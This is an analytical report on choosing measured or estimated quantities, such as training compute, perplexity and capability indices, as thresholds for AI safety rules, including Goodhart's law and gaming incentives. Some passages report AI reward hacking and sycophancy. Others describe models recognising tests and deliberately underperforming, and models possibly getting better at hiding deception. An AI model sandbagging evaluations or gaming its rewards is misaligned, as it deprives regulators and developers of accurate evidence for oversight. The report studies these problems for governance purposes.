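# Measured and Estimated Quantities as Targets for AI Safety Rules

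## What makes a safety metric measured or estimated

Many safety rules for artificial intelligence require a developer to stop, report to an authority or add safeguards when a quantity X reaches a level Y. Rule-writers have to choose X before they can debate Y. No instrument directly measures how dangerous an AI system is, so they have to use a proxy. Some proxies can be taken directly from a log or a fixed test, such as the amount of computation used in training. Others have to be estimated, either with a statistical model or by comparison with what would have happened otherwise, such as the share of developers' recent progress that is due to AI itself.

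The choice became practical in the autumn of 2026. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower capability gains so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed common limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other measurements. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei preferred capability thresholds that a qualified agency would set, and he named no values. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no initial limit either. In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity) is an excellent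 research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The disagreement affects which models a rule would restrict. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 has a better (lower) loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but a worse score on Anthropic's in-house capability index, 137 against 149. GPT-4.5 would therefore reach a limit on loss before o3, but o3 would reach a limit on the index first.

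A limit set in days can still depend on a judgment about capability. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. Anyone can count the days, but according to Diario TI, the legal version would apply to a model "much more capable" than its predecessors, and somebody has to judge which models those are.

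### Proxies, targets and things nobody can observe

A *measured quantity* is a number obtained by counting or by running a fixed procedure, without applying a statistical model to the records. An *estimated quantity* is a number inferred from records through a model, an adjustment or a comparison with what would otherwise have happened.

Measured and estimated metrics both usually serve as *proxies*, quantities that stand in for the one the rule is meant to govern. A proxy becomes a *target* when a rule attaches a limit, a duty or a reward to it. Somebody then gains or loses depending on its value, though the number and the procedure that produces it may stay the same.

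A *latent quantity* is something that analysts can't observe directly and instead infer from its effects. General capability is the usual example in AI. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of forecasting what AI agents can do, some of which first predict an intermediate quantity such as the principal component of scores across many benchmarks. A principal component is the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, minus the average score on that benchmark, the method finds one number $c_i$ per model and one weight $w_j$ per benchmark such that $s_{ij} \approx w_j c_i$. Testers record the benchmark scores, but $c_i$ has to be calculated from them, and its value depends on which benchmarks are included.

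An *adjusted estimate* is a measured number corrected for some other factor, such as training compute corrected for better algorithms. Suppose a training run used 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and analysts believe that current methods get three times as much out of each operation as those of a reference year. The adjusted figure is then 3 × 10²⁵. If the analysts can only place the efficiency factor between 2 and 5, the adjusted figure could be anywhere from 2 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵, even if the operations were counted exactly.

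### Seven candidates in order of directness

Directness is a matter of degree. The candidates that recur in proposals run roughly as follows, from the least inference to the most.

1. **Training compute.** The developer adds up the arithmetic operations that its chips carried out while training the model.
2. **Revenue.** Accountants add up a company's sales over a period, under rules about which sales belong to it.
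3. **Log-perplexity.** The developer runs a base model (one that has not yet had the later training that makes it reason or follow instructions) over text it has not seen, and averages the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each next token, a word or piece of a word.
4. **Benchmark pass rate.** Testers run the model on a fixed set of tasks and count the share that it completes correctly.
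5. **Time horizon.** Analysts find out how long tasks take skilled people, fit a curve to the model's success on tasks of different lengths, and read off the length at which it succeeds at a stated rate.
6. **Capability index.** Analysts fit one score per model to its results on many benchmarks.
7. **AI-attributable acceleration.** Analysts divide the observed pace of AI development by their estimate of the pace without help from AI.

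The line between measured and estimated metrics falls between the pass rate and the time horizon, because the time horizon is the first that requires fitting a curve to the recorded data. Measured metrics still involve judgement, since someone decides which experimental runs count as "training", which text the base model has to predict, and how many attempts a model may have at a task.

Metrics further down the list require more steps. To get the last number, an analyst may start with pass rates, fit an index to them, estimate how fast the index is rising, and then estimate how fast it would have risen without AI. An error in any step carries into the next. No record exists for the final comparison, because no company has developed its models twice, once with AI and once without.

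### Directness, verifiability and validity

When people call a number "hard" or "objective", they often mean three things at once, though a quantity can have any one of them without the others. *Directness* is how few inferential steps separate the record from the result. *Verifiability* is whether an outsider can repeat the work and get the same answer. *Validity* is whether the number rises and falls with the danger the rule addresses.

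OpenAI measures log-perplexity directly. It runs each base model over what Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed, held-out snapshot of company code, then takes an average. Third parties cannot currently verify the results because they would need both the base model and the code, which OpenAI keeps private. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* also notes this weakness.

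The Epoch Capabilities Index is the opposite case. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates this latent quantity from benchmark results, but outsiders can look up many of those results, or rerun the tests on a released model, and fit the scores again. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also gives an interval around each score. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. If a rule set a limit at 155, the model's score would be under the limit but its interval would extend well above it, so the rule would have to specify which of the two counts.

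Some estimates are indirect and not open to checking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated how much faster Anthropic's models are improving, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but defended them, saying the details could help others go faster.

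Verifiability depends largely on who has access, so a rule can change it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for testing every frontier company's base models. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that companies could share commercially sensitive metrics with only auditors or a few government officials. Evaluators embedded in a company could also be given access. Full publication is not always best, because a public test text can end up in the next model's training data, and a model trained on the text will predict it misleadingly well. Keeping the text secret helps keep the test valid but makes the result harder to verify.

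Validity matters most to a rule and is the hardest property to establish. With training compute, for example, a developer can count operations exactly, but the count is informative about danger only as long as more capable models come from bigger training runs. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI largely rest on that assumption, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

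Capability is a proxy for danger, since a capable model may behave well. Behaviour is also hard to measure, as Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* explains by contrasting AI with cars. A crash test gives a pretty good indication of what will happen in a real crash. But if a developer changes its training method and then sees fewer cases of deception, the model may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught. All three would lower the count, so counting incidents more carefully does not show which one happened.

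### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart described a problem with using statistics as targets in monetary policy. Central banks had seen that certain measures of the money supply moved together with spending and prices, so they tried to manage the economy by controlling those measures. Banks and borrowers then had a reason to move business into forms that the measures left out, and the relation weakened. Goodhart's law is usually summarized as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, applies the law to the benchmarks on which much AI oversight depends.

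The law is about incentives, so it applies to counts as much as to estimates. It also limits what a good track record can prove. Pachocki argues that perplexity has held up over time, because many research teams have worked hard to improve it and general intelligence has kept rising as perplexity has fallen. That is real evidence, but those teams all wanted the number to go down. A developer near a limit would want the reported number to stay up, and nobody has yet observed how well perplexity tracks intelligence under that incentive.

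### What to ask of any candidate

Before basing a rule on a number, it helps to know who produces it and how much choice the definition leaves them. Pachocki chose to report perplexity on OpenAI's own code because the company relies on that figure most, and he concedes that skill at predicting code is a poor proxy for the general abilities of models as old as GPT-2 and GPT-3. Using a different text would have produced a different curve. The room for choice tends to grow with the number of steps needed to produce the number. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. At the lower end there is hardly any acceleration to regulate. Drawing a conclusion from the evidence also involves discretion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated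 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. That is a fair reading of uncertain evidence, but it would be awkward to make a legal duty depend on whether something is "plausible".

Measured and estimated quantities also differ in what can change them after they are first reported. A count of operations for a finished training run should change only if somebody finds a mistake. But analysts fit the scores in a capability index jointly, so a new benchmark or a corrected result can shift the scores of models that have not changed. A developer could comply with a limit in March and exceed it in June without changing the model. These revisions often improve the estimate, so a rule cannot simply forbid them.

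Gaming a metric means changing the number without changing what it is meant to measure. Larsen and colleagues regard perplexity as harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, since it is at least a concrete metric, but they describe a crude way to do it, which is to build a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives any Z in the test text a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so the average is infinite too. An auditor would notice that at once but might miss a milder version. If the negative logarithm rises by 10 on one token in every hundred, the average rises by 0.1, which is more than the gap of about 0.08 that OpenAI reports between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. AI models can also game tests themselves. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran during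 it, but an AI model, as Issues in Science and Technology points out, can adapt to test conditions without being instructed to.

A proxy can stop tracking the danger even if no one games it. Pachocki acknowledges two ways this could happen to perplexity. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in text before answering, makes models far more capable without changing the base model's perplexity. Text also has some irreducible randomness, so the loss has a floor at an unknown level above zero. Near that floor, he expects small improvements in perplexity to accompany larger leaps in intelligence, so a limit that allowed equal steps in perplexity would permit larger and larger steps in capability. Benchmarks fail for a simpler reason, which is that a pass rate cannot exceed 100 percent. Issues in Science and Technology recommends that oversight bodies keep checking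 whether each metric still correlates with the risk it was chosen for, and that every major evaluation framework include a sunset clause under which a metric lapses unless someone shows that it still works.

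## How a limit changes the behaviour of those it binds

A developer that reaches a limit on some number can slow down, shift its effort to progress that the number leaves out, or manipulate the number itself. Economists have studied these responses for decades, mostly where employers pay workers by results, and their models help predict which response a given limit will produce.

### Effort moves to whatever goes unmeasured

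*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

In their model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into two tasks, $t_1$ and $t_2$, at a personal cost $K(t_1, t_2)$. The employer values both tasks but can measure only $t_1$, for which it pays a rate $\alpha_1$. The worker adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, more of $t_1$ makes $t_2$ more tiring, so the worker cuts back on $t_2$. Each extra unit of $t_1$ displaces $K_{12}/K_{22}$ units of $t_2$. Here $K_{12}$ is how fast effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and $K_{22}$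 is how fast the marginal cost of $t_2$ rises with $t_2$ itself. If the employer can measure $t_1$ perfectly, its best rate of pay is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{K_{12}}{K_{22}}$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the employer's gains from one more unit of each task. Suppose these are 10 and 8. If each unit of $t_1$ displaces half a unit of $t_2$, the employer should pay 6 rather than 10. If it displaces one and a half units, the best rate is −2, so the employer should discourage a task that it values and can measure perfectly.

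Holmstrom and Milgrom get a starker result for a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and without that attention the job is worthless. The best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for speed, because any bonus would lead the contractor to put all their effort into speed. This result depends on the contractor being willing to do some careful work without a bonus, which is plausible for many people but not for all.

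A limit acts like a penalty on the activity it measures. If a rule caps pretraining, the developer gains nothing from further pretraining, and some of its chips and researchers become available for other work. Under a perplexity limit, the developer could move them to chain-of-thought reasoning, whose gains perplexity does not measure. If it moved them to safety research instead, the limit would do more good than its designers expected. The effect of the limit therefore depends on which unmeasured activity competes most closely with the measured one for resources.

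The same paper contains an argument for crude limits. An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by restricting whatever competes with it, and restrictions are more useful when performance is hard to measure. Many offices ban personal phone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a rule limiting them to 2 percent of the day. Holmstrom and Milgrom interpret rigid bureaucratic rules as a reasonable response to poor measurement. They also find that the activity worth banning is the one that takes too much of workers' attention, and that it may be more valuable than an activity the employer allows. By that logic, a cap on pretraining could make sense even if pretraining were not the most dangerous thing a developer does.

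Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI training, with the AI model in the role of the worker. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted. Suppose the designers care about many qualities in an answer and give quality $i$ a weight $w_i$, but the training process scores only some of them, with weights $r_i$. If $\lambda$ is the degree to which scores drive the model's behaviour, the ratio of the weight the model acts on to the weight the designers intended is

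$$D_i = \begin{cases}\lambda\, r_i/w_i + (1-\lambda) & \text{if training scores quality } i\\ 1-\lambda & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a quality that training rewards at twice its proper weight has a ratio of 1.5, and an unscored quality has a ratio of 0.5. Wang and Huang explain sycophancy this way, since human raters tend to reward pleasing answers more than the designers would. They also argue that the problem grows as models use more tools, because pairs of tools can interact. If a fifth of pairs do, 10 tools create at least 19 qualities to check and 100 tools create at least 1,090. Unless spending on evaluation grows as the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero. Wang and Huang call the distortion inevitable, but their proof shows only that the result falls short of the ideal, not by how much, and in a particular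 case the shortfall could be small.

### Distortion and noise

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures with two parameters, risk and distortion. Risk is the variation in a measure that comes from chance. Distortion is the mismatch between the actions that raise the measure and the actions that advance the goal.

One can picture distortion as the angle between two vectors, one listing how much each activity adds to the goal and the other how much each adds to the measure. If danger rises equally with pretraining and with all other progress, its vector is (1, 1). A measure of pretraining alone has the vector (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away. An ideal estimate of overall capability has the vector (1, 1) and therefore no distortion, but it will usually be noisier. Rule-writers choosing between a measured and an estimated quantity are therefore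 often choosing between distortion and noise.

A distorted measure can still have tracked capability well in the past. If developers had always improved pretraining and everything else in step, a measure of pretraining would have tracked overall capability perfectly. The angle between the direction that most increases the measure and the direction that most increases capability would still be 45 degrees.

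### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law covers several failures, and a remedy for one may not help with another. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can make a metric $M$ diverge from the goal $G$.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from ordinary error. If $M$ equals $G$ plus noise, anyone who selects on $M$ also selects on the noise. Suppose the true capability of AI models averages 150 points on some index, with a standard deviation of 10, and the index's error has a standard deviation of 5. A model that scores 130 then has an expected true capability of 134, because low scores tend to include negative errors. A limit that admits low-scoring models will therefore admit models that are on average somewhat more capable than they look, even if nobody cheats. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable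 with any inexact metric, but a regulator who knows the size of the error can correct for it, as in this example.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system outside the range in which people observed the relationship between $M$ and $G$. One example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) cites an AI agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its designers rewarded it for hitting checkpoints, which usually goes with finishing the race, but it learned to circle endlessly, collecting the rewards. Rule-makers run a similar risk when they use data on past models to set a threshold for much more capable ones.

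In *causal* Goodhart, intervening on a measure breaks its relationship with the quantity it stands for. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers are both longer and better, so length may correlate with quality, but training a model to produce longer answers doesn't make them more informative. The same could happen with a limit on training compute. Suppose compute and capability have risen together partly because large budgets paid for both bigger training runs and better researchers. A cap on compute would leave the budget in place, so the researchers could keep improving capability.

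A trial might not reveal this problem. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* predicts that AI systems will make causal mistakes mainly once they are fully deployed, because the designers of test environments usually specify how everything in them fits together. A trial of a reporting rule without penalties would have a similar weakness, since developers would have no reason to change the relationship the trial was meant to check.

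*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly apocryphal story in which British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras. With an AI limit, the other party could be the developer. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) analyses a close parallel in the regulation of online platforms. If two versions of a harmful post mean the same thing but receive different harm scores, a platform can recommend the lower-scoring version and improve its results without reducing harm. Burnat and Davidson also defined a metric over whole classes of equivalent content, and it showed no such failure in the cases they tested. A similar approach for AI might be to give a model several versions of each task and count its best result, though somebody would have to decide which versions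 are equivalent.

The party that responds to a limit could also be the AI model. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this possibility aside on the grounds that its models were not powerful enough to manipulate their metric deliberately. Some later models can tell when they are being tested. Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of capability, agents will go from gaming an evaluation to actively degrading it, but they offer only a partial formal analysis.

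The harm these mechanisms do depends on how large the gap between metric and goal can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of gaps. If very large gaps are extremely rare, an extreme value of the metric usually reflects an extreme value of the goal. If they are less rare, it mostly reflects a large gap. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can know this tail in advance for general-purpose AI and that the strong form is a plausible default. For a capability limit, the practical risk is that a developer finds an easy trick that takes many points off the score. A regulator can learn something about this risk by paying people to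 look for such tricks.

### Scores mean less when some people game better than others

If every developer gamed its score to lower it by five points, a regulator could add five points back. Correcting the scores is harder when developers differ in how able or willing they are to game them.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in their *natural action*, which is what they would do if nothing depended on it, and their *gaming ability*, which is how easily they can raise that action. Observers see only the combined result, which reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action as the stakes rise. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) gives the example of American credit scores, which depend partly on how much of their available credit people use. A borrower can get a better score by spreading the same spending over several cards, without becoming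 less likely to default, and a lender can't tell this borrower from a prudent one.

A regulator can reduce the loss of information by relying on the score less. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, write the observed score as

$$z = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

where $\eta$ is the natural action, $\gamma$ is gaming ability, $m$ is how easy the score is to manipulate in general, and $\beta$ is how strongly the decision responds to the score. The decision-maker chooses $\beta z$ and wants it to be as close as possible to $\eta$. Take the simple case in which $m = 1$ and $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected squared error is then $(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$.

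A naive decision-maker, using data collected before anyone had a reason to game the score, would give it a weight of $\beta = 1$. The error would be 1, the same as if they ignored the score ($\beta = 0$). A decision-maker who re-estimates the relationship after each round of gaming eventually settles at a weight of about 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The best weight is about 0.59, with an error of 0.29. Staying there takes commitment, because people game less at 0.59 and the new data would justify a weight of about 0.74. If a regulator raised the weight in response, people would game the score more again.

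This result supports consequences that rise gradually with the score. Under a hard threshold, a tenth of a point can decide whether a developer may release a model, so developers have the strongest incentive to game the score when their model is just above the threshold. But Frankel and Kartik consider only linear rules, so their result doesn't show that a gradual rule is always better than a threshold, and a threshold may be easier to enforce.

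Evidence from Brazil complicates the theory. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, compares similar students who took the same test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an entrance exam for top universities. The gap between richer and poorer students was wider when the stakes were high, consistent with wealthier students preparing for the test. But the high-stakes scores also better predicted how students did at university, so preparation evidently carried some useful information. A capability limit probably would not benefit in the same way, because students taking an entrance exam want to show everything they can do, whereas a developer near a limit wants its model to look weaker than it is.

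### A model with two channels of progress

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) recommends "pre-gaming", or imagining how people would game a metric before adopting it. The model below pre-games one measured limit and one estimated limit. It is this report's own illustration, and its round numbers don't describe any real company.

Let capability be $C = x + y$, where $x$ is progress from pretraining and $y$ is all other progress. The developer maximises

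$$10(x+y) - \frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{y^2}{2} - \frac{cs^2}{2}$$

Each unit of capability is worth 10 to the developer, and further progress in either channel gets steadily more expensive. The developer can shade an estimate of its capability by an amount $s$, for instance by choosing favourable assumptions, and $c$ sets the cost of shading, including the risk of penalties. Without a limit, the developer expands each channel until another unit costs 10, which gives $x = y = 10$, a capability of 20 and a payoff of 100. The regulator wants a capability of 10.

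Suppose the regulator can measure $x$ exactly and halves it by setting the limit $x \le 5$. The developer has no reason to change $y$, so capability is 15 whatever the value of $c$.

Now suppose the regulator instead limits the estimate of total capability, so that $x + y - s \le 10$. Let $p$ be what the developer would gain if the limit were one unit looser. It reduces both channels to $10 - p$ and shades by $s = p/c$, since at that point another unit of shading costs as much as it saves. Putting these into the limit gives $2(10-p) - p/c = 10$, so $p = 10/(2 + 1/c)$ and

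$$C = 20 - \frac{20}{2 + 1/c}$$

| Cost of shading, $c$ | Capability under $x \le 5$ | Capability under the estimated limit | Amount of shading, $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 18.3 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| 1 | 15 | 13.3 | 3.3 |

The measured limit holds capability down better than the estimated limit when shading is easy, but worse when shading is hard. This comparison is a little unfair because it depends on the limits of 5 and 10, and a regulator who expected these responses would set stricter ones.

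To bring capability down to 10 with the measured limit, the regulator has to set $x \le 0$, which forbids all pretraining progress. The developer's payoff falls from 100 to 50. With the estimated limit, the regulator has to choose a value of $10 - 5/c$, and the developer loses $25 + 12.5/c$. At $c = 0.5$, the developer loses 50 under either limit. This break-even value of $c$ is the same for any capability target between 10 and 20.

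The two limits waste resources in different ways. An even cut to $x = y = 5$ without shading would cost the developer only 25. The measured limit adds 25 to that cost because the whole cut falls on one channel. At $c = 0.5$, the estimated limit also adds 25, which the developer spends on shading to publish a capability of 0 when its true capability is 10. At $c = 0.1$, the developer's total loss under the estimated limit would be 150, which is more than it earned before the limit, so it would rather shut down or move abroad.

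The regulator has to predict $y$ to set the measured limit, and has to know $c$, which developers have good reason to hide, to set the estimated limit. If it believes $c$ is 1 when it is 0.5, it will set the estimated limit at 5 and get a capability of 12.5 instead of 10.

The measured limit has an advantage only because of the assumption that nobody can shade $x$. If shading $x$ cost as much as shading the estimate, the limit $x \le 5$ would leave capability at 18.3 when $c = 0.5$. Reaching a capability of 10 would then cost the developer more under the measured limit than under the estimated one at every value of $c$.

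The model leaves out honest error. A real estimate could let through an AI system with a capability of 12 or stop one at 8, and these mistakes don't cancel out if harm rises faster than capability. If harm were the square of capability, for example, the average harm from these two systems would be 104, compared with 100 for a system at 10. A developer that could choose between several respectable methods would also tend to choose the one whose error helped it.

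It also treats the two channels as independent. If they compete for the same chips and researchers, we can represent this by subtracting $kxy$ from the developer's payoff. The developer's best choice of $y$ becomes $10 - kx$, so each unit that the limit removes from $x$ adds $k$ units to $y$. At $k = 0.5$ the increase in $y$ offsets half of the cut in $x$, and at $k = 1$ the limit has no effect on total capability. But if better pretraining makes later training more productive, $k$ is negative, and a limit on $x$ reduces $y$ as well. The choice between the two kinds of limit may depend as much on $k$ as on $c$.

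Finally, the model assumes that only the developer affects the number. An AI model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly adds to $s$ at no cost to the developer, possibly without the developer's knowledge. Heavier penalties for shading raise $c$ and so reduce the developer's own deliberate shading. They reduce the AI model's contribution only if they lead the developer to look for it and the developer finds it.

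## Training compute and revenue as thresholds

Legislators have mostly chosen training compute as the numerical threshold for AI rules. The European Union's AI Act and laws in California, New York and Illinois all use it, and the three American laws also use the developer's revenue. Both are measured quantities, but their values depend on how they are defined, and developers can often make a more capable model without increasing the compute that is counted.

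### Counting the operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods. One starts from the hardware:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ is how long they run in seconds, $H$ is the peak number of operations each can do per second, and $U$ is the share of that peak they achieve on average. Take GPT-4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained it on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The Commission takes the peak speed of an A100 to be about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the chips achieved a third of that over 95 days (8.2 million seconds), the total is

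$$25{,}000 \times 8.2\times10^{6} \times 3\times10^{14} \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 2.1\times10^{25}$$

If the hardware ran at half of its peak speed, as the Commission assumes in its example, the training compute would be 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI can look up the utilisation in its logs, but outsiders have to guess it.

The other method starts from the model:

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

$P$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. Each parameter needs about two operations per token to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. Meta reports training Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Digital Magazin's *Neu* attributes the same figure to the Austrian regulator RTR. The formula assumes that the model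 uses every parameter on every token, so it overestimates compute for many newer models, which use only a fraction of their parameters at a time.

Developers may use any method to estimate training compute, provided that, in their best judgement, the true figure is within 30 percent of the one they report. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU's threshold. The European Commission allows this margin partly because it wants the figure early. It expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts, when the figure is still a forecast rather than a measurement, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

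### The thresholds in law

Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. A lower threshold of 10²³ helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the draft had proposed 10²². The Commission raised it tenfold after deciding that the smallest models among its examples were unrepresentative because they were non-commercial research projects.

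California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same number, and so does SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. These laws include this number in their definition of a "frontier model", so they don't cover a model below it, however capable. RTR estimates that the training compute of Llama 3 405B is well above the EU threshold and well below the American one.

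All three states impose their heavier duties only on "large frontier developers", those with annual gross revenue above $500 million (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In New York, for example, any frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only a large one must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows quickly. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

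### What counts as training

The laws also differ in which operations belong in the total.

| Activity | EU guidelines | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic training data | Counted, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | Not counted | Not mentioned |
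| Training reward models, which score answers during training | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Safety testing | Not counted | Not mentioned |

Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model has produced. If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, the EU guidelines count the compute used to generate all 100. The American laws count compute used for the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". A developer could argue that generating data is none of these, while a regulator could argue that it is part of the training run.

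The EU's 2025 guidelines exclude research compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". This wording doesn't settle whether to count the compute when an AI agent runs the experiment, draws the lesson and designs the next training run. If the developer reuses an experimental model's weights (the values of its parameters), the compute used to produce those weights counts toward the total.

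### The case for compute, and the case against it in 2024

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the best-known case for using compute as a threshold. It argues that developers know roughly how much compute they will use before they start training, that they can measure it easily, and that outsiders can check the figure. It also argues that more compute tends to produce more capable models, so developers would find it hard to stay under the threshold without giving up capability.

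Electricity records might help check a developer's reported training compute. An A100 draws up to about 400 watts. If it does 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, then 2 × 10²⁵ operations take about 22 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. A developer that reported a quarter of those operations but used all that power would have to explain the difference. The chips might also have been serving customers or running experiments, so power records are better evidence that a large run was possible than that it took place.

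Heim and Koessler called training compute a crude proxy for risk and recommended it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination. They didn't think it should determine what precautions a developer takes. The EU's rebuttable presumption is fairly close to that advice.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, was more sceptical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. One of her examples was Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from the year before with over 20 times as many parameters. By the formula above, Falcon 180B used only about five times as much compute, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on much more text, but that is still a large gap for one year. Hooker preferred thresholds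 that move as new models appear, combined with other measures of risk.

Both papers came out before developers had put much effort into reasoning models. Transformer reported Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks GPT-5's total training compute was probably lower too. A compute limit set between the two would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5, the more capable model.

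The GPT-5 case supports Hooker, though it may reflect a shortage of chips as much as a change in how compute relates to capability. Transformer cites an Epoch analyst's estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 10²⁷ operations would have needed at least 200,000. OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers, and reasoning offered similar gains for far less compute. Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to need more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. If they were right, compute and capability stopped rising together for only one generation of models, which would be almost as awkward for a regulator as a permanent break.

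### How capability grows without the count

Better algorithms are the most familiar cause. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a developer can match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with one that takes 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. The American laws would cover the first model but not the second.

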